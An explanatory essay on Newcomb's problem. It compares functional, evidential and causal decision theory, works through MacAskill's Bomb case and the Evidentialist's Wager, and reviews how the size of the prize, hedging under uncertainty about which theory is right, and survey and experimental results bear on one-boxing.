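With a 99% predictor, returning "one box" is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000, or $990,010. Returning "both boxes" is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. In general, one-boxing is worth *M*(2*R* − 1) − *Rk* more than two-boxing. *M* therefore matters again, and at the usual stakes FDT recommends one-boxing if *R* is above about 0.50025. The agent believes what it sees but doesn't use it to rule out the cases in which the box is empty.

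MacDermott and colleagues separate two features of FDT that are easy to confuse. The first is its broad notion of dependence, on which the prediction depends on the agent's procedure. The second is *updatelessness*, their term for not updating on the observation. They work out what happens if a theory has one feature without the other.

| Theory | Second box opaque | Both boxes transparent |
|---|---|---|
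| EDT | One box | Both boxes |
| CDT | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| FDT | One box | One box |
| FDT with updating | One box | Both boxes |
| CDT applied to policies, without updating | One box | One box |

So an agent could leave behind the thousand it can see without accepting FDT's unusual account of dependence. It would only have to choose a policy by its effects and ignore what it has seen since.

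FDT's account of dependence also has problems, because what a procedure returns for a given input is a mathematical fact. Applying FDT therefore requires working out what would follow if a mathematical falsehood were true, and Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do this in general. Defenders appeal to simple examples. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) describes someone who predicts that a calculator will return 76 for 34 + 42. The prediction and the calculator's answer depend on the same function, addition.

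In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill objects that most predictors don't need to use anything like the agent's decision procedure. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. On the most natural reading, FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends two-boxing, even when the second box is opaque. MacAskill then imagines changing a simple physical cause in small steps until it becomes a predictor that reasons about the agent. At some point, a tiny change must switch FDT's recommendation.

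For an agent with a strong preference, that switch also takes one-boxing from being worth *k* less than two-boxing to being worth almost *M* more. Abram Demski, who defends theories of this kind, replies in the comments on MacAskill's essay that small changes can alter CDT's advice too, for example by shifting probability between two possible causal structures. This is true, but near the point where its advice changes, CDT values the two acts almost equally. It's harder to accept that an imperceptible change in the predictor could make leaving $1,000 behind worth nearly a million.

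### Binding yourself and deciding

A simpler defence of one-boxing appeals to plans instead of procedures. Meacham's Cohesive Decision Theory recommends leaving the thousand because the agent would earlier have wanted to bind itself to do so. Schwarz reports that when he taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, few of the one-boxers were following EDT. Many argued that committing to one-boxing would make the predictor likely to put in the million, and agreed that this reasoning also favoured taking one box when both were transparent.

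Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, agrees that an agent should commit itself if it can do so before the prediction. But by "binding" he means turning one's future self into an automaton that carries out the plan, so a bound agent takes one box without deciding to. In Schwarz's view, a rational agent might therefore end up one-boxing, but it can't rationally *decide* to one-box.

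If that is right, the fact that you had a good reason to commit to leaving the thousand doesn't give you a reason to leave it if you never committed. An agent who never committed and now sees the million can regret not committing and still take both boxes. Defenders of FDT would say that the agent should act as though it had committed, which Schwarz denies.

Schwarz uses *Newcomb's Revenge* to answer the suggestion that everyone should commit now to taking one box, in case they ever meet such a predictor. In this game, a demon puts the million in the opaque box only for people who would take two boxes in the ordinary problem. Everyone in the game takes both boxes, so people disposed to two-box in the ordinary problem get $1,001,000 and people disposed to one-box get $1,000. Schwarz sees no reason to think that people are more likely to face the ordinary problem than the Revenge.

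With perfect predictors, being bound to one-box gains *M* − *k* in the ordinary problem and loses *M* in the Revenge. Binding is therefore worthwhile only if the ordinary problem is more likely than the Revenge, by a factor of about 1.001 at the usual stakes. Caring more about the prize raises the stakes in both games and brings this factor closer to 1, but it isn't evidence about which game the agent will face. A commenter on Schwarz's post points out that people often reward those they judge to be trustworthy, whereas vengeful demons are rare. This seems a good reason to become trustworthy, but less clearly a reason to commit to leaving money in boxes.

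### When seeing the million isn't proof

A predictor that works by simulation must show the simulated agent a full box to find out how it would respond. An agent that sees a million might therefore be the simulation, although we have so far assumed that it is sure the boxes are real. As with opaque boxes, even CDT can then recommend one-boxing if the agent cares about what the real person receives.

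This means the agent can see a full box without knowing whether the real one is full, so *M* counts under EDT as well. The argument doesn't apply to an agent that knows it is real, which is the case where FDT disagrees with the other theories.

### Bomb

MacAskill's main objection to FDT is a case in which ignoring what you can see would kill you. You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and if you take that box you will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you to find out which box you would choose. She put a bomb in the left box if she predicted that you would take the right one, and otherwise put nothing in it. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note to tell you that she predicted you would take the right box.

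You are also the last person in the universe, you have a happy life, and nobody will ever predict your actions again, so your choice can't affect your reputation or any future prediction. EDT and CDT both recommend paying the $100. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking the box with the bomb.

His description leaves out what the simulated person saw. A commenter on the essay points out that if the simulation saw an empty left box, your response to a bomb had no influence on the prediction, and a theory like FDT can recommend the right box. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) repairs the case by having the predictor forecast what you would do on seeing the bomb. (It also replaces the $100 fee with a glitter bomb that would take hours to clean up.)

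Let *q* be the predictor's error rate and *L* the disvalue to you of burning to death, in dollars. With the repaired prediction and the original fee, these are the two policies:

| Policy if you see a bomb | Predictor is right | Predictor is wrong | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the left box | No bomb, so you lose nothing | Bomb, so you lose *L* | *qL* |
| Take the right box | Bomb, so you pay $100 | No bomb, so you take the left box for free | (1 − *q*) × $100 |

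*Functional Decision Theory* treats dying in the desert as equivalent to losing $1,000,000. If *L* is also $1,000,000, a policy of taking the bomb has an expected loss of a millionth of a trillionth of a dollar, while a policy of paying costs almost exactly $100. FDT recommends taking the bomb because you would almost never be in a position to do so.

A strong enough fear of death reverses this advice. FDT recommends paying once *qL* exceeds (1 − *q*) × $100, or when *L* is more than about $100 divided by *q*. With MacAskill's predictor, that threshold is a hundred trillion trillion dollars. If you give avoiding such a death absolute priority over money, FDT recommends paying whenever the predictor has any chance of being wrong.

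The threshold is much lower with less accurate predictors:

| Predictor is wrong | FDT recommends paying if *L* is more than about |
|---|---|
| Once in 100 cases | $9,900 |
| Once in 10,000 cases | $1 million |
| Once in a billion cases | $100 billion |
| Once in a trillion trillion cases | $100 trillion trillion |

So FDT doesn't always recommend taking the bomb. If the predictor is only 99% accurate, almost everyone should pay to avoid it. But in MacAskill's version, few people could honestly claim to fear death enough for FDT to recommend paying, since many would drive across town to save $100 despite a far greater risk of a fatal crash.

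With transparent boxes, a stronger preference for the million widens the disagreement between FDT and the other theories, because a policy of leaving the thousand tends to secure the million. In Bomb, FDT agrees with the other theories once your fear of death is strong enough, because a policy of taking the bomb saves $100 at some risk to your life.

### Is it too late to use the odds?

Demski thinks we should judge a choice in Bomb by its expected value before the prediction. For people who would take the left box, the odds against ever seeing a bomb in it are a trillion trillion to one. Complaining about the rare exception is like losing a bet at excellent odds and then calling the bet irrational. He adds that a decision problem should include an account of how agents get into it, and that we should judge agents by how well they do across all the cases that account allows.

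MacAskill relies on a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*, which says that if you are certain of the state of the world and of what each act will bring, you should choose the act with the best result. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes the same point in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026). He argues that it doesn't matter how unlikely the situation was, because you are now in it and know that burning to death will bring you no benefit.

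The comparison with gambling is weaker than it looks, because a gambler who has lost can't recover the stake, while someone looking at the bomb can still take the other box. Demski could answer that a person who would back out on seeing the bomb never had the good odds. That explains why it is good to be someone who would take the left box, but not why such a person should still take it after seeing the bomb, when doing so would save only $100.

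Bentham's Bulldog gives another example. Everyone in the world is asleep, and a predictor that is 99.9% accurate wakes only the people it thinks will painfully cut off their own leg thirty years later. You woke up thirty years ago and must now decide whether to cut off your leg. Almost everyone who follows FDT would end up in your position, so its defenders can't dismiss the case as a trillion-to-one accident.

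Suppose that staying asleep is worth nothing. By FDT's calculation, you should cut off your leg if your waking life is worth more than about 1.001 times as much to you as avoiding the injury. This reason gets stronger the more you love your life, although nobody can now take those thirty years away. The case has much the same structure as the traveller's debt to the driver, except that you give up far more and there is nobody to repay. People who would pay the driver but not cut off their leg may be moved more by gratitude or honesty than by what they would have wanted to commit to.

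*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory* suggests a compromise in which everyone commits now to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to earlier, and then takes the bomb out of loyalty to their past self. This leads to the act FDT recommends without claiming that the act itself is rational. MacAskill similarly argues that CDT can assess character as well as acts, so it may be best to be the sort of person who performs an act that CDT rejects.

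Neither suggestion gives an uncommitted person a reason to take the bomb. According to the 2026 essay, whether anyone could keep such a commitment with their life at stake is an empirical question. Someone who still has to decide between the bomb and the $100 fee hasn't bound themselves in Schwarz's sense.

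## Should the size of the prize matter if you are unsure which theory is right?

Many people who know the arguments on both sides are unsure which theory is right, and Robert Nozick thought even confident people would waver if the amounts changed. According to Slate, he began as a lukewarm two-boxer, though two decision theorists urged him to "join the millionaires' club". By the 1990s, he had observed that even resolute two-boxers would leave the open box if it held only $1, and that all but the most diehard one-boxers would take both boxes if it held $900,000. He wrote in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993) that it would be "unreasonable to place absolute confidence" in any single principle of decision (quoted in Schmidtz and Wright, *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, 2008).

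The $900,000 case is weak evidence of doubt. EDT recommends taking both boxes when the open one holds that much, unless the predictor is right more than 95% of the time, so a one-boxer who switches may be following EDT. Schmidtz and Wright overlook this. They say that someone with absolute confidence in expected utility reasoning would take one box even if the open box held close to $1 million. But their predictor is right 90% of the time, so EDT recommends taking both boxes once the open one holds more than $800,000.

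The $1 case is better evidence, since CDT recommends two-boxing for any positive sum. But people might also give up the dollar because they doubt the story. Schmidtz and Wright imagine that the closed box is on a distant stage, that someone is thumping around underneath, and that the predictor also works as a magician. With a million at stake, they would not take Nozick's word that the choice can't affect the box. Even under CDT, a chance of about one in a million that it can would justify leaving a dollar. Searching under the stage could remove this doubt, but not doubt about whether CDT is right.

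### Nozick's two weights

Nozick proposed counting both kinds of expected value. An act's *decision value* is its value under EDT times one weight, plus its value under CDT times another. (He later added a third term for what an act symbolizes, which might cover a gesture like Asimov's.) With a 90% accurate predictor and the usual stakes, one-boxing is ahead by $799,000 under EDT and two-boxing is ahead by $1,000 under CDT. If EDT has a weight of 0.01 and CDT has 0.99, one-boxing is ahead overall by $7,990 − $990, or $7,000.

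*The Evidentialist's Wager*, by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, explains that Nozick thought both theories have normative force and that these weights measure how much each has, rather than how likely each is to be right. Someone who gives EDT a weight of 0.01 thinks that an act's being good news is always a minor reason to do it, and would still think so after settling every philosophical question. Someone else might believe that only one theory is right but not know which. They may want to *hedge* by giving some weight to a theory they think is probably wrong when a great deal is at stake under it.

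### How much doubt is enough?

Let *c* be the agent's credence in EDT, and suppose that the rest of its credence is in CDT. Suppose also that both theories measure outcomes on the same scale of utility. MacAskill's proposal is to choose the act with the highest *meta expected value*, which is the average of its values under the two theories, weighted by the agent's credence in each. The derivation is short:

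- Under EDT, one-boxing is better by *Md* − *k*. Weighted by credence, this counts for *c*(*Md* − *k*).
- Under CDT, two-boxing is better by *k*, which counts for (1 − *c*)*k*.
- One-boxing has the higher meta expected value when *c*(*Md* − *k*) exceeds (1 − *c*)*k*. Adding *ck* to both sides gives *cMd* > *k*, or *c* > *k*/(*Md*).

With a predictor that is 99% accurate, *d* is 0.98, so at the usual stakes the agent should take one box if its credence in EDT is above about 0.001. Someone who is 99.8% sure of CDT should therefore take only one box. The thresholds below are for a prize of $1,000,000, with utility equal to dollars.

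| Open box holds | Credence in EDT needed, 99% predictor | Credence in EDT needed, 90% predictor |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | About 1 in 980,000 | 1 in 800,000 |
| $1,000 | 0.10% | 0.125% |
| $100,000 | 10.2% | 12.5% |
| $500,000 | 51% | 62.5% |
| $900,000 | 91.8% | EDT recommends both boxes |

This reproduces Nozick's pattern. With a 99% accurate predictor, a two-boxer with a credence of 0.0002 in EDT would take the extra box if it held $1,000 but leave it if it held $1. A one-boxer who is 90% sure of EDT would take both boxes if the extra box held $900,000.

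Under this rule, *M* matters even to someone who thinks CDT is almost certainly right, because every tenfold increase in *M* divides the required doubt by ten. If the agent gives the prize absolute priority over the sure gain, any positive credence in EDT is enough, provided the act is some evidence about the box. The Calvinist who puts heaven above all earthly pleasure would then have to resist temptation unless they were completely certain that EDT was wrong.

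The threshold is low even when the predictor is only moderately accurate. *Real-world implementation of Newcomb's thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques* describes an experiment in which researchers predicted people's choices with 73% accuracy from their mouse movements. If that accuracy held for both choices, the threshold at the usual stakes would be about 0.2%.

### Reasons to hedge

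MacAskill and colleagues start with cases in which both acts are equally good under one theory. Suppose the open box holds $980,000 and a 99% predictor may have put $1 million in the other. Under EDT, each act is worth $990,000, while under CDT two-boxing is better by $980,000. Someone who is 90% sure of EDT can therefore take both boxes without doing worse under either theory. Now suppose the open box is always empty. The acts are then equally good under CDT, but taking only the closed box is better by $980,000 under EDT, so even someone who is 90% sure of CDT can take only the closed box without doing worse under either theory.

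Both choices seem sensible. But if you should simply do what the correct theory recommends, you have no reason to make at least one of them, because the correct theory, whichever it is, is indifferent in one of the two cases. MacAskill and colleagues conclude that, in some sense, you should take account of theories you think are probably wrong. They acknowledge that this is weaker than the claim that you should hedge. A convinced causalist could accept it but consult EDT only to break ties, and would then take both boxes if the open one held even a cent.

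MacAskill uses two examples to show that one theory can outweigh another. The first is the choice between a wish and a stick of gum, with a million doses of a cure in place of the wish. In the second, the closed box may hold a million doses and some gum, and the open box certainly holds another million doses. He expects people to take one box in the first case, where only gum is at stake under CDT, and both boxes in the second, where only gum is at stake under EDT.

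The second example works only if the predictor is almost perfect. If the predictor is 99% accurate, then under EDT taking one box saves an expected 990,000 lives and taking both saves 1,010,000. An evidentialist with no doubts about EDT would therefore take both boxes, so we can learn little about hedging from our own willingness to do so.

In *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, MacAskill (2016) applies the idea to two other cases where people's reactions seem to conflict. One is the smoking lesion, where most people recommend smoking, as CDT does. The other is Egan's Psychopath Button, where Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths but is nearly sure that only a psychopath would press it. Most people think he should not press it, although CDT appears to recommend pressing if he is confident that he isn't a psychopath.

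Hedging could produce both verdicts, but only with suitable numbers. In the smoking example with *M* = 10, *k* = 1 and *d* = 0.6, anyone whose credence in EDT is below about 17% should smoke. If *M* = 1,000 and *d* = 0.48, the threshold falls to about 0.2%. People who recommend smoking don't usually ask how bad the cancer is. They may think that the smoker's craving screens off the act, in which case EDT also recommends smoking and they have no reason to hedge.

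### What would it be worth to know?

Suppose a time machine delivers a book from the year 10,000 that proves which decision theory is correct. It costs $5 to read, and you will forget it once you have chosen. MacAskill and colleagues think it would be reckless not to buy it when lives depend on the choice. Yet under EDT, buying the book and taking one box is worse than just taking one box, and under CDT the same is true of taking both. You have no reason to buy the book under either theory, so if you should buy it, the reason must come from your uncertainty about which theory is right.

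People who care more about the prize should pay more for the book, but only up to a point. Suppose that your credence in EDT is 10%, the open box holds $1,000 and the predictor is right 99% of the time, whether or not you read the book. If the prize is $5,000, hedging recommends taking both boxes. There is a 10% chance that this is a mistake, which under EDT costs $3,900, so the book is worth $390. Once the prize is above about $10,200, hedging recommends taking one box, however large the prize is. There is a 90% chance that this is a mistake, which costs $1,000, so the book is worth $900, even if the prize is a billion dollars.

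### The Evidentialist's Wager

In their 2021 wager, MacAskill and colleagues extend this reasoning to an altruist. Suppose an open box holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease and a closed box may hold ten. With a 99% accurate predictor, one-boxing saves 8.8 more lives in expectation under EDT, while two-boxing saves one more under CDT. An agent with only 1% credence in EDT should take both boxes, because 1% of 8.8 is less than 99% of one. Hedging would favour one-boxing only if the stakes under EDT were more than 11.25 times as high.

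The paper argues that the stakes are much higher than that. The universe probably contains many people who reason as the agent does and face similar problems. Her taking one box is evidence that they will too, and therefore that more of the people depending on them will live. An altruist should count these lives under EDT, but they make no difference to the choice under CDT, because she can't influence anyone else's decision. If her one-boxing makes each stranger 1 percentage point more likely to one-box, 1,025 strangers are enough to tip the balance toward one-boxing. The paper cites Nick Bostrom's estimate that Earth alone could sustain 10 million billion future human lives.

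They conclude that an altruist who is nearly certain of CDT should therefore usually act as EDT recommends. They say the same argument supports FDT over CDT, because FDT also counts such correlations. The argument gives no extra reason to someone who wants the cure only for their own child, however desperately, because other people's boxes add nothing to that person's *M*.

Some people elsewhere may tend to do the opposite of what the agent does. If there were enough of them, EDT would recommend two-boxing. The authors think this unlikely unless the agent has reason to believe she is unusual, and they add that an exact balance between these people and those who choose as she does would be a striking coincidence. If the universe is infinite, the two choices are harder to compare, because either is evidence that infinitely many people will be saved. The authors suggest comparing larger and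 larger regions around the agent. The stakes under EDT then grow without limit, so any positive credence in EDT is enough to favor one-boxing. They admit that this method conflicts with the principle that a world is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody.

They also acknowledge how surprising it is that beliefs about distant future people should affect what an uncertain agent does with two boxes. A causalist could take this as a reason to reject hedging. An agent who hedges gives up a dose that would certainly save someone, mainly because of people she is 99% sure are irrelevant to her choice.

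### Putting two theories on one scale

All these calculations compare a gain under one theory with a loss under another. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty find such comparisons very hard. If you are torn between a theory that tells you to kill one person to save five and a theory that forbids killing, it's unclear how to compare four extra deaths under the first with a forbidden killing under the second.

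MacAskill and colleagues think that decision theories are easier to compare, because EDT and CDT can use exactly the same values for outcomes and differ only in the probabilities. A decision theory is about how to act on your values, not what to value, so a life or a dollar should count equally under both. This seems right for outcomes, but it doesn't follow that a dollar of expected value lost under EDT should count the same as a dollar lost under CDT when you are deciding between the theories. Suppose we instead scaled each theory's margin between the two acts to 1, so that equal credence gave them equal influence. The agent would then take one box whenever its credence in EDT was above a half, whatever the size of the prize (provided the theories disagreed), so the effect of *M* depends entirely on the shared scale.

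To answer critics who might suspect that the scale was chosen to favour EDT, the authors give a case where it favours CDT. The open box holds $10,000 for a good charity, and the closed box may hold $20,000. The agent's evil twin, who always makes the same choice, faces a problem with half these amounts and gives his winnings to a cause that undoes the charity's work dollar for dollar. The twin reduces EDT's margin for one-boxing from $9,600 to $4,800 but leaves CDT's margin for two-boxing at $10,000. The agent would now need a credence of about 68% in EDT to take one box, compared with 51% without the twin.

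### When the doubt is tiny

If the prize is large enough, a theory the agent thinks is almost certainly false can determine what the agent does. One way to avoid this is to give EDT no credence, as proposed in the title of an online post, *If we can find a problem where EDT clearly and irrevocably gives the wrong answer, we should not give it any credence*. The post discusses XOR Blackmail, in which EDT recommends paying a letter-writer even though paying has no effect on whether there are termites. According to one reply, this standard is too strong because it might leave no theory with any credence. That worry is reasonable, since CDT has trouble with Death in Damascus and FDT has trouble with the Bomb problem.

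According to the same discussion, a very small credence in a theory need not decide the choice. A 0.01% chance of a million dollars is worth only $100, so at the usual stakes someone with 0.01% credence in EDT should take both boxes to get the extra $1,000. But with a 99% accurate predictor, the same person should take only one box once the prize exceeds about $10.2 million.

The case of John, the prisoner with the red light, shows a problem with this kind of hedging. According to both CDT and FDT, he should keep his dollar. But if he hedges and gives EDT a credence of 1%, he should pay to rig the device as long as escaping torture is worth more than a few thousand dollars to him, as it surely is. He would be paying for a useless sign because of a theory he is 99% sure is wrong. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to reject this form of hedging, whatever they think about Newcomb's problem.

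### A theory for choosing theories

The rule of maximizing meta expected value is open to doubt. Under its main rival, My Favourite Theory, agents follow whichever decision theory they find most credible and ignore the others. An agent that is unsure whether to hedge or follow My Favourite Theory seems to need a third theory to choose between them, then a fourth, and so on. MacAskill and colleagues call this a major challenge and assume it has a solution.

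A causalist shouldn't expect the extra doubts to cancel the effect of the prize. Suppose an agent favours CDT and has credence *h* in hedging and 1 − *h* in My Favourite Theory. Hedging favours one-boxing by *cMd* − *k*, and My Favourite Theory favours two-boxing by *k*. If the agent weights these margins by its credences, it should one-box when *hcMd* exceeds *k*. With a credence of 10% in EDT and 10% in hedging, *hc* is 0.01, which is still about ten times the threshold at the usual stakes. Each further layer of doubt multiplies *hcMd* by another fraction, but a large enough *M* can make up for any finite number of layers. However, this calculation also hedges at the second level, so it can't persuade someone who rejects hedging altogether.

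Such a person may say that the rational act is whatever the correct theory recommends. If CDT is correct, a hedger who takes one box gives up $1,000 and gains nothing, since being unsure of CDT doesn't change what is in the box. In ethics, defenders of hedging can reply that what morality requires is a separate question from what it is rational to do when you don't know what morality requires. As MacAskill and colleagues admit, that reply isn't obviously available here, because EDT and CDT are already theories of what it is rational to do. They suggest that an altruist could treat the two as rival moral theories, but this wouldn't help someone who just wants the money.

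The causalist's answer is consistent, but it is of little use to an agent that can't tell which theory is correct. Telling the agent to follow the correct theory is like telling a bettor to back the winning horse. The agent still has to choose, and it seems odd to forbid it to consider how much it would lose by being wrong. The analogy is imperfect, though, because a horse's chances are facts about the race, whereas a credence in EDT is not the chance of anything happening to the boxes. MacAskill and colleagues leave open whether people ought to hedge, and argue only about what follows if they should.

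### What people choose

Polls might help an uncertain agent decide how much credence to give each theory. In the latest PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, which David Bourget and David Chalmers ran in 2020, 1,071 philosophers answered the question about Newcomb's problem. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 31% of them accepted or leaned towards one box, 39% two boxes, and 31% gave some other answer. Another 714 skipped the question or weren't familiar enough with the problem. Among the 48 decision theorists, 21% favoured one box and 73% favoured two, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, an online analysis.

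Specialists thus prefer two-boxing by more than three to one. *Normative uncertainty in Newcomb's problem*, a post on LessWrong, notes that an earlier split of 2.85 to 1 among specialists is far short of the thousand to one that would justify taking both boxes at the usual stakes. An agent who turned the 2020 split into a credence of 22% in EDT and hedged would take one box unless the open box held more than about $219,000. But a poll of experts doesn't measure the probability that a theory is right, because the experts may share the same mistake and some one-boxers accept FDT or another theory instead of EDT.

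Non-philosophers have given very different answers. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reviews earlier results and adds two experiments with American adults recruited online.

| Who chose | Number | Prize ÷ sure gain | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scientific American* readers, 1974 | 652 | 1,000 | 74% | 26% |
| MacCrimmon and Larson's participants, 1979 | 19 | Not given | 89.5% | 10.5% |
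| Shafir and Tversky's participants, 1992 | 40 | 12.5 | 65% | 35% |
| Online adults, first experiment | 99 | 1,000 | 84.8% | 15.2% |
| Online adults, second experiment | 92 | 1,000 | 33.7% | 66.3% |
| LessWrong survey, 2012 | 1,183 | Not given | 61.4% | 6.6% |

The magazine's readers and the LessWrong members chose to reply, so they aren't a representative sample of any wider group. In the LessWrong survey, most of the remaining 32% gave no answer or said they didn't understand the problem.

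The two online experiments offered the same amounts and got opposite majorities. In the second, the researchers recruited people through a different website and explained that the machine had collected its information beforehand. They also asked participants what they would receive if the prediction was wrong, while in the first they had asked only about correct predictions. The researchers suspect that the extra questions made the biggest difference, because they reminded people that whether the money was there was already settled. In both experiments, the researchers excluded about 71% of participants, mostly for failing checks on attention or understanding, so the results come from unusually careful readers.

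They also asked people to imagine forgetting their choice overnight and to say which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. A causalist would expect two-boxers to prefer learning that they had refused the thousand, since that is better news. But in the second experiment, 56 of the 61 two-boxers preferred to learn that they had taken it. These two-boxers may have reached CDT's conclusion without separating good news from good choices as its defenders do.

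When the stakes are small, researchers can pay people real money. In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) offered a sure $1 and a possible $3 that depended on what an AI system had supposedly predicted. They never said how reliable the system was, and no AI actually made predictions. In their first study, 41 of 100 people took one box, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel decided the contents. In the second, with 601 people, 42% to 45% took one box with the AI and about 15% did without it.

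EDT doesn't explain these choices well. When the prize is only three times the sure gain, EDT recommends one-boxing only if the predictor is right more than two-thirds of the time. In the second study, participants in the AI groups put its accuracy at about 62% on average, and one-boxers and two-boxers gave similar estimates. If the predictor is 62% accurate for both choices, two-boxing is worth about 27 cents more under EDT. Some participants may have been more confident than the average, but many seem to have given up the dollar when neither theory supported doing so.

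None of these studies tests whether a bigger prize makes the same kind of person more likely to take one box. Comparing them won't answer this either, because two experiments with identical amounts differed by 51 percentage points. Weber (2016) observes in *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox* that later writers have largely kept Nozick's original sums. The LessWrong post announced a poll of readers about the payoffs, but commenters disagreed about whether to give the ratio at which they would be willing to take one box or the ratio at which they would insist on it.

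MacAskill and colleagues mention their own study, in which people were more likely to take one box when the stakes were higher for EDT than for CDT. They give no sample size or percentages, and there doesn't seem to be a published experiment that varies the amounts and reports how many people switch. Their result fits Nozick's observation, and they count it as some support for hedging. But it doesn't show whether people are right to respond to the amounts this way, and a person who gives up a dollar for the chance of a million may doubt the predictor's honesty more than they doubt CDT.
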